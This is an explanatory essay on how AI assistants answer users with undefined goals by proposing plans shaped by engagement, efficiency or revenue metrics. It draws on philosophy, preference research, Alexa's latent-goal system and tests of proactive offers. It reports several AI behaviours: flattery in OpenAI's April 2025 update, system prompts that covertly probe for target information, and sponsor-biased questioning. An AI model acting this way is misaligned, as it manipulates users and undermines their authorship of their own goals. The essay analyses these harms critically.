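# How AI systems fill an undefined user goal with suggestions optimised for engagement or efficiency

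## What it means for a user to have no defined goal

A user has an *undefined goal* when they have not yet settled what they want, which differs from having a goal and not stating it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude still reply to a user with an undefined goal, often with a *suggestion*, meaning a next step, option, plan or offer that the user did not specifically ask for. Companies tune assistants using measures such as return visits or finished tasks, and the worry is that a user with no goal of their own will take up whatever suggestions score well on those measures.

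In an invented example, a woman who has left her job writes to an assistant, "I have three free months. What should I do?" She receives a twelve-week plan with an online course that ends in a certificate, a side project to show employers, and a daily check-in with the assistant. The plan is sensible and easy to start, but she did not mention employers, qualifications or wanting someone to check on her.

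Questions about what to do in one's own life are common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered it for unique users, and ran an automatic classifier on the remaining 639,000 or so. Roughly 38,000 conversations, or 6%, came from people asking what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of those concerned work and career. The count includes people who know exactly what they want and are asking how to get it, so it doesn't show how many were undecided.

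### Three kinds of gap

She left nearly every detail out of her message, but not all for the same reason. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines a "gap" as a detail that the user has not specified and the system has to decide, and it sorts gaps by what the user has or hasn't settled.

An *underconstrained* gap is one that any reasonable choice would fill. Someone who asks a flatmate to buy milk without naming a brand will be happy with any brand. In an *underexpressed* gap, the user has a definite answer in mind but hasn't fully stated it. A man who asks his sister to book "the Italian place" for his birthday means one particular restaurant, and she could book the wrong one. In an *indeterminate* gap, the user has no answer yet but is not indifferent. A couple repainting a bedroom may start with no colour in mind and work out what they want by looking at sample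 cards, rejecting four on sight before choosing the fifth.

Only the couple have an undefined goal. If asked directly, the milk drinker will reply "I don't mind", the man will name the restaurant, and the couple will have to say they don't know yet.

One short message can contain all of these gaps. The time of the daily check-in, nine or ten, is underconstrained. If the woman has already promised her father two weeks, that commitment is underexpressed, and a friend would have known about it. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) makes the same point about research work, where a human colleague who shares the context may find a target specific enough while an AI system does not. The purpose of the three months is indeterminate. They could be for rest or for leaving her trade. The twelve-week plan fills every gap in the same confident tone, so she cannot tell from reading it which parts are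 harmless defaults and which part sets the purpose of her summer.

Ram and colleagues built their categories from the philosophy of mind and action and then applied them to published systems. They searched the ACM Digital Library, an archive of computing research, for work published from January 2016 to August 2026 at eleven venues of SIGCHI, a professional body for human-computer interaction, and found 1,352 records. Two of the researchers screened the titles and abstracts separately and excluded the same 977. They read the remaining 375 papers in full, excluded 182 and added five that the search had missed, leaving 198. For each system they coded what its design *presupposes* about the user, because a paper describing a system does not show what anyone was thinking. Applying the categories to people is therefore a further step. The corpus also covers open-ended creative work such as writing,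 coding and design, which differs from deciding how to live for three months.

Even so, two of the findings bear on the woman's case. First, systems mostly respond to an indeterminate gap by generating candidates for the user to pick from, and Ram and colleagues say that other candidates would have led the user to a different intent. She was given only one. Second, almost all of the systems act on whatever the user types, without distinguishing ideas the user is considering from decisions the user has made.

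### Partial plans and missing ends

People typically leave parts of their plans open, and the philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on that fact. He argues that people plan ahead because they cannot deliberate about everything at the moment of acting and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gives the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he intends to catch the flight, he has to work out how to get to the airport, and his other plans rule out some of the options. He cannot take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost.

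The man who wants to be home on Sunday has a fixed goal and is missing only part of the means, so he can tell which options are relevant. The woman with three free months presumably has constraints too, such as rent, family and a date when her money runs out. These rule out some options, but they don't make any option relevant in the way that a flight makes a cab relevant. Earning a certificate, taking a walking holiday and resting at home for twelve weeks may all be compatible with everything she has already decided.

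Another part of Bratman's account applies once the user accepts a suggested goal. A person who has settled on something will normally not reconsider it without a relevant change in what they believe or want. Bratman thinks this is reasonable, since reconsidering takes time and upsets other plans. It can be rational to carry on with a plan that one would have dropped after stopping to think. He has in mind intentions that the person had good grounds to form, but a user would presumably be just as reluctant to reconsider a goal accepted from an assistant, whether or not she had good grounds for accepting it.

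### Preferences that form during the choice

Bratman's traveller already cares about speed and cost when he chooses between the cab and the bus. Psychologists have questioned how often people have such preferences before they choose. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while choosing, rather than retrieving it from memory, and it is influenced by how the options are presented. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the experiments behind the idea and illustrates it with a baseball umpire who says that pitches are neither balls nor strikes until he calls them.

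The classic evidence comes from a gambling study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each.

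Anyone with a fixed ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) reversed themselves at every opportunity, putting a higher price on the riskier bet each time they had chosen the safer one. They weren't indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of their choices at 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. The ratings were as high when they reversed as when they stayed consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

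Preference reversals also occurred when people gambled with their own money. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), 44 people played 53 complete games in a Las Vegas casino with chips they had bought themselves. Among the bets with favourable odds, they chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later priced the riskier one higher. Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments meant to discredit the result but found it again. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

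That last result limits what one can conclude, but it doesn't apply well to the three-month case, because the woman decides once, gets feedback late if at all, and faces no visible penalty for wanting one thing on Monday and another on Thursday. A better reason for caution is that constructed preferences are easy to find in choices between bets of nearly equal value. Hardly anyone has prior opinions about such bets, whereas people do have opinions about rest, money and their families. The gambling studies support the fairly modest claim that when a person has no ready ranking, the way they are asked partly determines the ranking they give.

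*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which people listed their own objectives for a consequential decision. Participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. They may have forgotten these objectives, in which case their goals were underexpressed, or they may have formed them only when they saw them written down. The two cases look the same to an outside observer.

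Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, wrote the distinction into a formal model. At turn *t* of a conversation the user has a set of formed requirements, *I*ₜ. Beyond it lies a second set, *R*(*I*ₜ), of refinements that the user has not formed but could adopt if the assistant brought them up. The update rule is

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ { the members of *R*(*I*ₜ) that the assistant's reply touches on }

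and the user can voice only what is in *I*ₜ. So a person who wants a poem about a pet, and has not got as far as "cat", has no answer to "what type of pet?", but a draft with a cat in it may prompt "yes, that". It is a neat account of why clarifying questions fail with undecided people. It also assumes that *R*(*I*ₜ) contains only things the user already leans towards, so that the assistant can uncover wants but never redirect them. Kim and colleagues say openly that real users may lack any initial direction and build their intents entirely in the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what forms. "I have three free months" is close to that extreme.

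### Why an assistant favours one reply over another

If an assistant's reply can shape the user's goal, it matters how the reply came about. The language model behind an assistant is first trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. It trains the model on examples of good responses, then has it write responses to prompts, rates them with reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Some of these signals concern correctness or safety, and others reflect what people like, including ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to a full plan and not to a question, this training on human feedback will make plans more common, even without a rule that favours them.

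A *system prompt* is text that the company running an assistant places before the user's messages, usually hidden from the user. It can set the tone of replies or instruct the model to end each one by offering further help. The company can change it quickly because the model itself stays the same. In April 2025, after an update made one of OpenAI's models flatter users, the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. Restoring the previous model took about another 24 hours.

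A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that a designer optimises in place of the actual goal. With the flattering update, OpenAI wanted replies that did people good, but it measured whether people liked the replies. It treats its pre-release test scores as a proxy for usefulness, and the scores for this update generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

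### The concern and its two parts

A person who has not decided what she wants asks an assistant for direction, and it suggests a goal and the steps to reach it. The assistant was more likely to suggest that goal than others because training, instructions or product tests had favoured replies that raise engagement (how much and how often people use the product), efficiency (how many tasks they finish in a given time, whatever the tasks are worth) or revenue. She accepts because the plan looks productive, then spends three months on a goal that neither she nor anyone acting for her benefit chose.

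The two claims here are that the user's goal came from elsewhere and that its source was optimising for something else. Neither is very alarming alone. People often get goals from others, and a friend's suggestion to walk the coast path can lead to the best month of someone's life. People also deal daily with sellers whose aims differ from theirs. A traveller who wants the cheapest flight can decline the insurance because she knows what she came for.

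The combination is a problem because a person with no defined goal has nothing to check the offer against. David Bau, in *The Art of Wanting* (2026), lists three requirements for wanting something well: understanding what a choice implies, specifying it, and recognising afterwards whether one got what one had in mind. The woman with the plan had nothing in mind, so she has little to compare her certificate with. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By that definition, she could complete all twelve weeks and exercise only half of control, achieving a goal she did not set.

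A suggestion can help even when it is wrong, because people work out what they want partly by seeing what they don't. Someone who reads a plan for a certificate may realise that she needs a rest instead, which is a good outcome. She may also learn from a list of options that a course exists. Return visits and finished tasks often do go along with benefit, and where they do, the second claim loses most of its force. Some of the evidence cited for that claim is also older than the wide use of chat assistants. *Self++* (2026), a framework for designing AI support, warns that engagement optimisation and manipulative interface design steer behaviour while eroding the user's sense of authorship, but the studies it cites for this date from 2019 and 2021.

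The two claims also need different evidence. Experiments can test the first by recording who contributed which part of a goal, and follow-up over weeks can show whether what people want changes afterwards. Testing the second requires knowing what the developer rewarded, and the companies hold most of that information.

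## How an assistant that proposes goals differs from an ordinary tool

People ordinarily think of a tool as a means to a goal the user already has. Someone who wants a shelf on the wall picks up a hammer, and if the shelf turns out to be a mistake, the hammer isn't held responsible. The philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek (2006) describes and rejects this view in *Materializing Morality*. On this view, engineers design a technology to solve a problem or fill a need, and the only ethical questions are whether the goal is good and whether the technology works safely.

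The woman with three free months doesn't fit this picture well. She went to her assistant without an end and came away with one.

### Five things and four questions

| | Who supplies the end? | Who or what picks the next step? | Has someone tuned it for an objective other than the user's? | Does it adapt to the user's replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | The user | The user | No | No |
| Satnav | The user, by entering a destination | The satnav, turn by turn | Mostly no, since driver and maker both want a quick arrival | To the car's position, not to what the driver thinks of the route |
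| Spreadsheet template | The user, within headings that the template's author chose | The user | Rarely | No |
| Video feed | The user, loosely ("something to watch") | The feed | Yes, usually for clicks or viewing time | To clicks and viewing, hardly ever to words |
| Conversational assistant | The user or the assistant | Either | Partly, since training rewards what people like as well as what is correct | Yes, to whatever the user writes |

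The assistant differs from ordinary tools most clearly when a user has no goal in mind, though no single column of the table sets it apart. A hammer goes unused, a satnav without a destination shows a map of the car's current location, and a budget template stays empty. In the same situation, however, a feed starts playing something, and an assistant writes a twelve-week plan.

The satnav is hard to classify because goals come in levels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* separates higher-level goals from the lower-level goals that serve them. When a road closes and a satnav offers another route, it helps the driver change a low-level goal (cross by the old bridge) while the higher one (reach the hospital by ten) stays the same. In that sense satnavs have proposed goals for years, and hardly anyone minds, because a driver can judge the new route by whether she arrives on time. An assistant works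 in much the same way for a man who wants a letter translated. The assistant's row in the table therefore covers a range of uses, only some of which differ greatly from the satnav.

A template's human author supplies part of the user's goal. A household budget with rows for rent, food and savings, but none for money sent to a parent abroad, reflects someone's idea of a well-run household, and a user with no view of her own may well adopt it. But the author wrote the same headings for everybody and usually gains nothing from what the user types under them.

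A video feed is the tool most similar to an assistant, because a company has tuned it for its own purposes and it adjusts to each viewer. But a feed can only suggest more videos, so the most it can do directly is take up the viewer's time, while an assistant can suggest that someone leave their profession.

### Tools have always shaped ends

One could object that ordinary tools already shape people's goals. The psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote in 1966 that a person whose only tool is a hammer will be tempted to treat everything as a nail, a remark Today in Science History traces to his book *The Psychology of Science*. According to Boing Boing (2014), just before this he described admiring an automatic car wash, then realising that it would wash anything that got inside as though it were a car. Maslow was writing about research methods. If the existing ones couldn't handle the parts of the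 mind that interested him, he would have to give up his questions or invent new methods. A scientist who gives up a question because no instrument suits it is choosing goals to fit the available instruments.

Madeleine Akrich (1987) argued in *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* that designers build a *script* into a device, meaning a set of assumptions about who will use it, where, and how. One of her examples is a solar lighting kit for developing countries. A French government agency wanted to meet a need for lighting there and to help French makers of solar cells create markets. The makers' client was the agency, not the person using the lamp, and the agency had to answer to the countries receiving its gift. The makers and the agency therefore needed the kit to work whatever users did to it. The makers chose sealed batteries and non-standard plugs to prevent tampering, and wires of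 a fixed length because longer ones would waste power. They also left out a separate light switch because it would have given users another way into the system, though this was inconvenient when the lamp hung high in the middle of a room.

The kit contained no software and could not adapt to anyone, yet its design served purposes that its users did not help set. Akrich also warns against inferring a device's effects from its design alone, because a script is only a project until real users take on the roles it sets out or invent others. In rural Senegal, the authorities gave small generators to village youth associations, which used them for plays and parties, lent them to members and rented them to other villagers.

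Verbeek uses the term *technological mediation* for the way technologies in use help to shape what people perceive and do. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, he considers a person who wants to prepare meals quickly and uses an oven that heats food quickly. That person may end up regularly eating instant meals alone, though nobody aimed for that. A more serious example is ultrasound, which makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, an indicator of the risk of Down's syndrome. The scan therefore presents the pregnancy to the parents as a matter of health, disease and possible prevention. *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, his separate paper on ultrasound and abortion, argues that technologies help to make people the moral subjects they are.

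This objection mostly succeeds. It rules out a sharp line between neutral tools and assistants. A microwave can change what a person eats for dinner for twenty years, which is arguably a bigger effect than most conversations with an assistant will have. If the worry were only that a device affects what its user ends up wanting, it would also apply to ovens, which people accept.

The influence may still be harmful. Dutch critics of an earlier proposal to build morality into devices said it would attack human freedom and hand moral questions to engineers. Verbeek replies that laws limit freedom too, and that few people would protest against a speed bump where children play. He partly accepts the second complaint because designs, unlike laws, are not made democratically. He therefore wants users and pressure groups to have a say while a technology is still being designed.

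### What an assistant adds

Verbeek also notes that a script works through material, not meaning. A speed bump slows a driver because it can damage her car, whereas a traffic sign slows her because of what it signifies. The assistant works through meaning, like the sign. The woman's plan states that she should aim for a certificate, while nothing on a microwave states that its owner should eat alone.

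A stated goal has one clear advantage over a built-in one because the user can read it, dispute it and ask for reasons. The assistant will answer, for example, that employers like certificates and that daily check-ins help people keep going. But these are reasons only for someone who already wants to impress an employer, and a user with an undefined goal may accept the suggested goal because the argument for how to reach it sounds sensible.

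The assistant also tailors its reasons to the individual user. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) reports a series of online studies with 3.5 million people, in which messages matched to a person's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Those figures are maximums, and buying something from an advert is very different from adopting a goal. But the advertisers had only a rough guess at each person's personality, whereas people voluntarily write to an assistant at length about their own circumstances.

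People also bring assumptions to a conversation that they don't bring to a kitchen or a speed bump. Burr and colleagues cite psychologists who found that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant and clear unless something suggests otherwise. A user who reads a friendly, well-argued page about her own three months could easily take it for disinterested advice.

### Software with a different objective

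Burr and colleagues wrote before chat assistants were in wide use, and their main examples are recommender systems, the software that picks videos, news or products for each user. They model software and user as two agents with separate goals. The software's "goal" is simply a quantity that a designer has fixed for it to raise. It takes an action, such as showing a video, the user responds, and the software updates its estimates and acts again. At each turn the best action *a* is the one with the highest expected utility:

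EU(*a*, *s*ᵢ) = Σⱼ P(*s*ⱼ | *a*, *s*ᵢ) · U(*a*, *s*ⱼ)

*s*ᵢ is the present state of the software's environment, which here means the user's behaviour. Each *s*ⱼ is a possible next state, P is the estimated probability that the action will lead to it, and U is the value the designer assigns to it, perhaps one for a click and zero for no click. The user's predicted reactions enter the sum through P. Unless the designer includes the user's welfare in U, it affects the sum only when it changes what the user does.

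This can benefit the user. In what Burr and colleagues call *trading*, the software offers something that benefits both sides, as when a news site gets clicks by showing a reader articles she values. In *nudging*, it uses a bias or mental shortcut to influence the user without changing the incentives much, and the user may gain or lose. They treat coercion (removing options or attaching conditions to them) and deception separately.

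Clicks alone don't reliably show which of these is happening. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment that used data from six news outlets, including the BBC. For each outlet, researchers compared popular stories with less popular ones from the same section and day, and inferred a scoring rule for what its readers found appealing. When they used the BBC readers' rule to rank 33 outlets, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* ranked above the BBC, even though these readers had gone to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that such software may learn what people can't resist rather than what they want.

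That diagnosis assumes that the user has a real want that her clicks can differ from, but Burr and colleagues acknowledge that a user may have no real goal or intention at all. When such a user receives an offer, nobody can tell whether it is trading or harmful nudging, because she has no settled goal for it to serve or frustrate. At best, she can judge it later, but by then the suggestion may have influenced the standards she judges it by.

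A chat assistant fits Burr and colleagues' model only loosely, since its training objective is partly the user's own. It probably doesn't calculate expected utilities when it replies, but the model doesn't require that, because a rule of thumb that emerged from experiment can serve the same purpose. Burr and colleagues also assumed that people could communicate with such software only through clicks, not in ordinary language. Someone using an assistant can write "no, I'm exhausted, I don't want a project", which is far more informative than closing a tab.

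### The adviser on commission

A closer human comparison is an adviser who earns commission, such as a broker who sells pensions. Like the assistant, the broker talks, gives reasons, adapts to the client and gains more from some answers than from others. People still often get useful advice from brokers, and one way to manage the conflict of interest is to impose duties on the adviser. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes extending those duties to conversational agents by treating them as *fiduciaries*, who must act in the best interests of the person they advise. At a minimum, they would have to disclose conflicts of interest. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to reveal that funding to a user asking about small-business loans. In bad enough cases, the agent could refuse to advise and explain why.

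The comparison is unfair to the assistant in one respect, because the broker earns money on each sale, while a general-purpose assistant may have no reason to prefer one merchant to another. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that when an assistant shows a shopper the alternatives, or tells her that nothing meets her requirements, the merchant will see weak salesmanship but the shopper will keep more control over her choice. Merchants who want an agent to sell for them should run a separate one that is openly commercial.

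In other respects the broker is more transparent than an assistant. His client knows roughly what he is selling. An assistant's equivalent of a commission may be a thumbs-up or a return visit, and few people would think of a daily check-in as a sale. The broker also knows which product pays him and can disclose it. If months of training on people's ratings have made an assistant lean towards full plans, its own developer may struggle to say how strong the leaning is.

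Disclosure also works best when the bias is in the recommendation, but bias can enter earlier, through the questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shopping agent to examine what happens when sponsorship affects only the choice of questions. Suppose an assistant asks about battery life because the sponsor's phone has the best battery. The shopper answers truthfully, and a recommender that has no information about the sponsor follows her answer. She may still get the wrong phone, because she cared more about the camera and nothing prompted her to mention it. The simulation isn't evidence of harm to real buyers, and it includes cases where the sponsored item was the best option. But it shows how steps that each look honest can lead to a biased outcome. A person with an undefined goal is especially open to this, since the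 questions she gets may determine which considerations she thinks about at all.

Shoppers can also defend themselves. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request for a table is enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. But to be useful, the table needs columns for the things the person cares about. Someone comparing flights can name price and arrival time, while the woman with three free months would have to ask the assistant what the columns should be.

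### When a suggested path counts as chosen

She could have turned the plan down. Nobody removed an option or lied to her, so by Burr and colleagues' definitions she was neither coerced nor deceived. If the plan was still not her choice, there must be another reason.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, survey the main philosophical accounts of what makes an action a person's own. In the best-known account, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, people act autonomously when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by, so a smoker who hates his craving does not smoke autonomously. The woman may pass this test easily, because she wants to take the course and, when she thinks about it, is glad that she wants to. But she would also pass if someone had planted the desire in her, and Bonicalzi and colleagues note that accounts of this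 type usually have to accept the awkward result that manipulated people can count as autonomous.

They also describe mixed accounts, which they attribute to Alfred Mele and John Christman. These require both endorsement and critical thinking, meaning that a person can put her motives into perspective and change her mind. This suits the case better because it depends on something she either did or didn't do. She could have noticed that, before she opened the chat, she had no interest in certificates, and asked herself whether she wanted one anyway. If she did so and kept the plan, it is hers wherever it came from, just as a walk on the coast path can be hers after a friend suggests it. She can do this in week three as well as on day one, although people tend not to reopen plans once they have started. If she never does, she has accepted the plan only in the sense of not refusing it.

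Not refusing a suggestion is weak evidence of choosing it, because refusing would have settled little. Had she turned down the certificate, she would still have had three free months and no plan, and the assistant would have had another suggestion ready. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) proposes instead that when an assistant acts on a user's behalf, the user should be able to recognise the action as something she would or could have done herself. This standard is hard to apply to an undecided person, because it is unclear what she would have done, and nearly any action is something she could have done.

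A more practical check is to ask what would have happened if the first suggestion had been different. *The Boundaries of Automation* proposes that people who start out alike may endorse different goals after a long exchange if the AI gives them different, equally plausible sequences of proposals. If the woman would have taken up a walking holiday just as warmly had it come first, her enthusiasm for the certificate is mostly due to the order of the suggestions. That alone is no grounds for complaint, since no way of presenting options is neutral and a friend's idea may also win by coming first. She has a complaint if the certificate came first because plans like it score well on the developer's metrics, and she never stopped to consider whether she wanted it.

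The user may not feel that anything is missing. *Behind the Paper*, a researcher's blog post, calls this the "autonomy paradox", in which people feel freer as personalised choices multiply but lose control over how their preferences form. The researcher says the idea came from reading and everyday observation, not from an experiment or dataset.

One experiment suggests that people do notice when a machine supplies their goals, at least when its part is obvious. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on their past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while others had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflection. Participants rated their authorship of the goals from 0 to 100, and the first group averaged 95 and the second 36. The model's goals were better formed (more specific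 and easier to measure, for instance), but people felt less committed to them. Among the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those who had received theirs.

This weakens the idea that people will follow any path that looks productive, because many of these people didn't. But they had no chance to edit, reject or discuss the goals, and they knew where the wording came from. The woman's plan came in answer to her own question, and she can change any part of it. Chi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people felt more ownership of AI-written text the more influence they had over it. Moving the start date and swapping one course for another might therefore be enough to make the plan feel like hers before she has decided what the three months are for.

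## How a system produces a next step the user did not ask for

Assistants were offering people things they hadn't requested years before any of them could write a twelve-week plan. In November 2020, Amazon gave its voice assistant, Alexa, a feature that guesses what a customer will want next. When someone asks how long tea should steep, Alexa suggests starting with five minutes, then offers to set a timer. The engineers Anjishnu Kumar and Anand Rathi explained the method in Amazon Science's *Alexa gets better at predicting customers’ goals*. The method is old, but it is easier to follow than a language model because each part does one job, and newer systems have kept some of its ideas.

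### Alexa's latent goals

Amazon calls the timer a *latent goal*, a goal that is implicit in a customer's request but not directly expressed. Acting on a latent goal often requires a different *skill*, Amazon's word for an app that runs on Alexa. SiliconANGLE (2020) gives the example of a customer who asks for a company's stock price and then hears a recommendation for a financial skill.

A *trigger model* first estimates whether the moment suits a suggestion. Its inputs include the text of the current session and whether the customer accepted earlier suggestions. Amazon learned from early experiments why this step was needed. When a customer asked for "recipes for chicken", one of the prototypes followed up by offering to play chicken sounds. Amazon doesn't explain the mistake, but it may have come from the shared subject, which is one of the signals the finished system uses.

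If the moment is suitable, a *discovery model* picks the suggestion. It has learned which requests tend to follow one another, for instance that people who ask about steeping tea frequently go on to ask for a timer. One of its measures is *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how common a request is in a particular context with how common it is across all Alexa traffic. For a first request *x* and a later request *y*, the standard formula is

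PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y*) ]

Suppose Alexa has a million conversations on record (the numbers here are invented). Customers ask for a timer in 50,000 of them, or 5%. In 1,000 conversations someone asks how long to steep tea, and 400 of those people, or 40%, then ask for a timer. That is eight times the overall rate, and log₂ 8 gives a score of 3. Another 300 then ask about the weather, but customers do that in 30% of all conversations, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, which is how the formula removes requests that are merely popular.

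This measure is also known to overrate rare events. If only ten of the million conversations include a request for whale song, and one of those requests follows a tea question, whale song is a hundred times as common after tea as in general. That one customer gives whale song a score of 6.6, more than twice the timer's. The discovery model therefore also checks whether the customer was rephrasing an earlier command or giving a new one, and whether the two requests share a value, such as the number of minutes.

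Other components then pass the details to the second skill, so the customer doesn't have to repeat "five minutes". In this case, Alexa was the first to mention five minutes.

The last step is *bandit learning*, named after slot machines. A gambler with a row of machines has to divide his money between trying each one and playing the one that has paid best so far. Similarly, a program tries out suggestions, records how each one does, and shows the ones that do poorly less and less. If 30 out of 100 customers accept the timer and 2 out of 100 accept a fact about tea, the program soon stops showing the fact. Amazon says its models track whether recommendations are "helping", but doesn't say how they measure this.

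Amazon's blog post does say that early figures showed higher customer engagement with some developers' skills. *Latent Goal Discovery*, Amazon's page for those developers, presents the feature as a source of new traffic, with an expected 15% increase in dialogs for participating skills and more than 200% in some cases. These figures measure the number of conversations, which developers reasonably care about, but not how many tea drinkers were glad of the timer.

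### What people commonly do next

The method finds what people commonly do next, which may not be what this person wants. In the invented figures, 600 of the 1,000 tea drinkers never asked for a timer, perhaps because they were looking at a kitchen clock. A wrong guess about tea wastes a few seconds. In Amazon's other example, a customer asks about the weather at the beach, and Alexa infers that she may be planning a trip and would like more information for it. That may be right, but she may also be asking because her son is there, or because she hasn't decided whether to go.

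The word "latent" is misleading in the last case because it implies that a goal already exists and only needs uncovering, as with the man who wanted one particular Italian restaurant. If the customer is still undecided, an offer to help with the trip adds a goal they did not have.

The data also leave out whatever people do without Alexa. A person who hears the forecast and goes back to bed makes no further request, so the system would have no data leading it to suggest that. In a similar system built from the questions people ask after leaving a job, courses and vacancies would probably score well, and rest would hardly appear, because people don't need to ask a computer for it.

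### Where a language model's suggestions come from

ChatGPT and Claude have no table of which request follows which and can propose nearly anything, but some of their proposals come from a similar regularity in their training text. The LessWrong forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* uses three imaginary writers to illustrate what a model learns from predicting text. Larry is rude and impulsive, Bob is polite and careful, and Alice is clever, helpful and honest. A model trained on enough text from all three becomes good at predicting each, and it continues new input in the style of whoever would typically write it. The post adds that a real model probably contains no separate module for Larry.

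When the woman with three free months asks what to do, her question resembles the openings of many articles and forum threads about career breaks. These typically recommend courses and side projects, so a model is likely to recommend them too. As with Alexa, this reflects what is usual, but a model can take account of anything else she writes. If she mentions that she is exhausted, the typical answer changes.

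Ordinary training text now includes output from earlier chatbots, so a model can pass its behaviour on to a future one without anybody choosing this. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* calls this "direct inertia". It can also happen through *synthetic data*, which is text that developers generate with one model to train another. If today's assistants habitually end with an offer to draw up a schedule, tomorrow's may learn to do the same.

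Training on people's ratings could reinforce the habit of making *proactive offers*, which are unrequested offers to do something further, just as it can favour full plans. Such an offer adds one line to read and can make an answer look more helpful.

The system prompt can add further instructions. During the flattery episode of April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared extracted copies of ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after OpenAI's first fix. He reported that the faulty version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of the conversation. An OpenAI employee said this prompt had "unintended behavior effects". But OpenAI later restored the older model as well, so the prompt was probably only part of the cause.

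Companies that build products on a language model also write system prompts, which can contain goals that users don't see. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a paper on customer service chatbots, prints prompts that instruct a model to answer the user's questions while trying to find out a piece of "target information". Before asking for it, the model must answer the user and then write one transitional sentence that refers to something in its previous reply, gives a reason for the question and leads into it naturally. A customer would probably think the question came from ordinary interest in her problem, although the company had chosen it before she said anything.

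### A test without a system prompt

Learned habits and hidden instructions can produce the same sentence, so a reader can't tell which is responsible from the answer alone. One way to find out is to remove the system prompt and see whether the sentence still appears. A researcher who was about to join Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in a March 2026 LessWrong post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. The post followed a dispute on Twitter about *teaser endings* in ChatGPT's replies, which are closing lines that hint at withheld information so that the user sends another message.

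The researcher asked several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models one question known for provoking teasers, "How can I rake my yard?" None of the 450 answers ended with a teaser. The researcher then gave eight models from three companies randomly selected questions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of test instructions, and found no teasers in 864 answers. The researcher did find offers of extra work.

| Model | Answers | Answers with a proactive offer |
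|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

Some of the samples are small. Claude Opus 4.6 made an offer in 6 of its 33 answers, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 34%. The gap between the two smallest GPT models and the rest is far too wide to be due to chance.

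The post attributes the teasers to the system prompt, partly because they never appeared without one and partly because of timing. They seem to have started on several ChatGPT website models at once and then stopped on all of them. The researcher could still get a teaser from the raking question on 16 March but not on 17 March. One edited prompt would explain a quick, simultaneous change better than separate retraining of each model. The researcher allows that training may have left the models easy to push into this behaviour, and calls the dating speculative because it relies on when people began to tweet about the teasers.

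This is a reasonable inference, but the test never reproduced the teasers. The case would have been much stronger if the same questions had produced teasers when run with ChatGPT's own prompt. Without that, the result can't separate the prompt's effect from other differences between the website and the bare models. The test also used single questions with single answers, so it can't show whether teasers appear later in a long conversation. A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers and wrongly labelled three as teasers. The researcher corrected these by hand, but the post doesn't describe a similar check for teasers the model missed.

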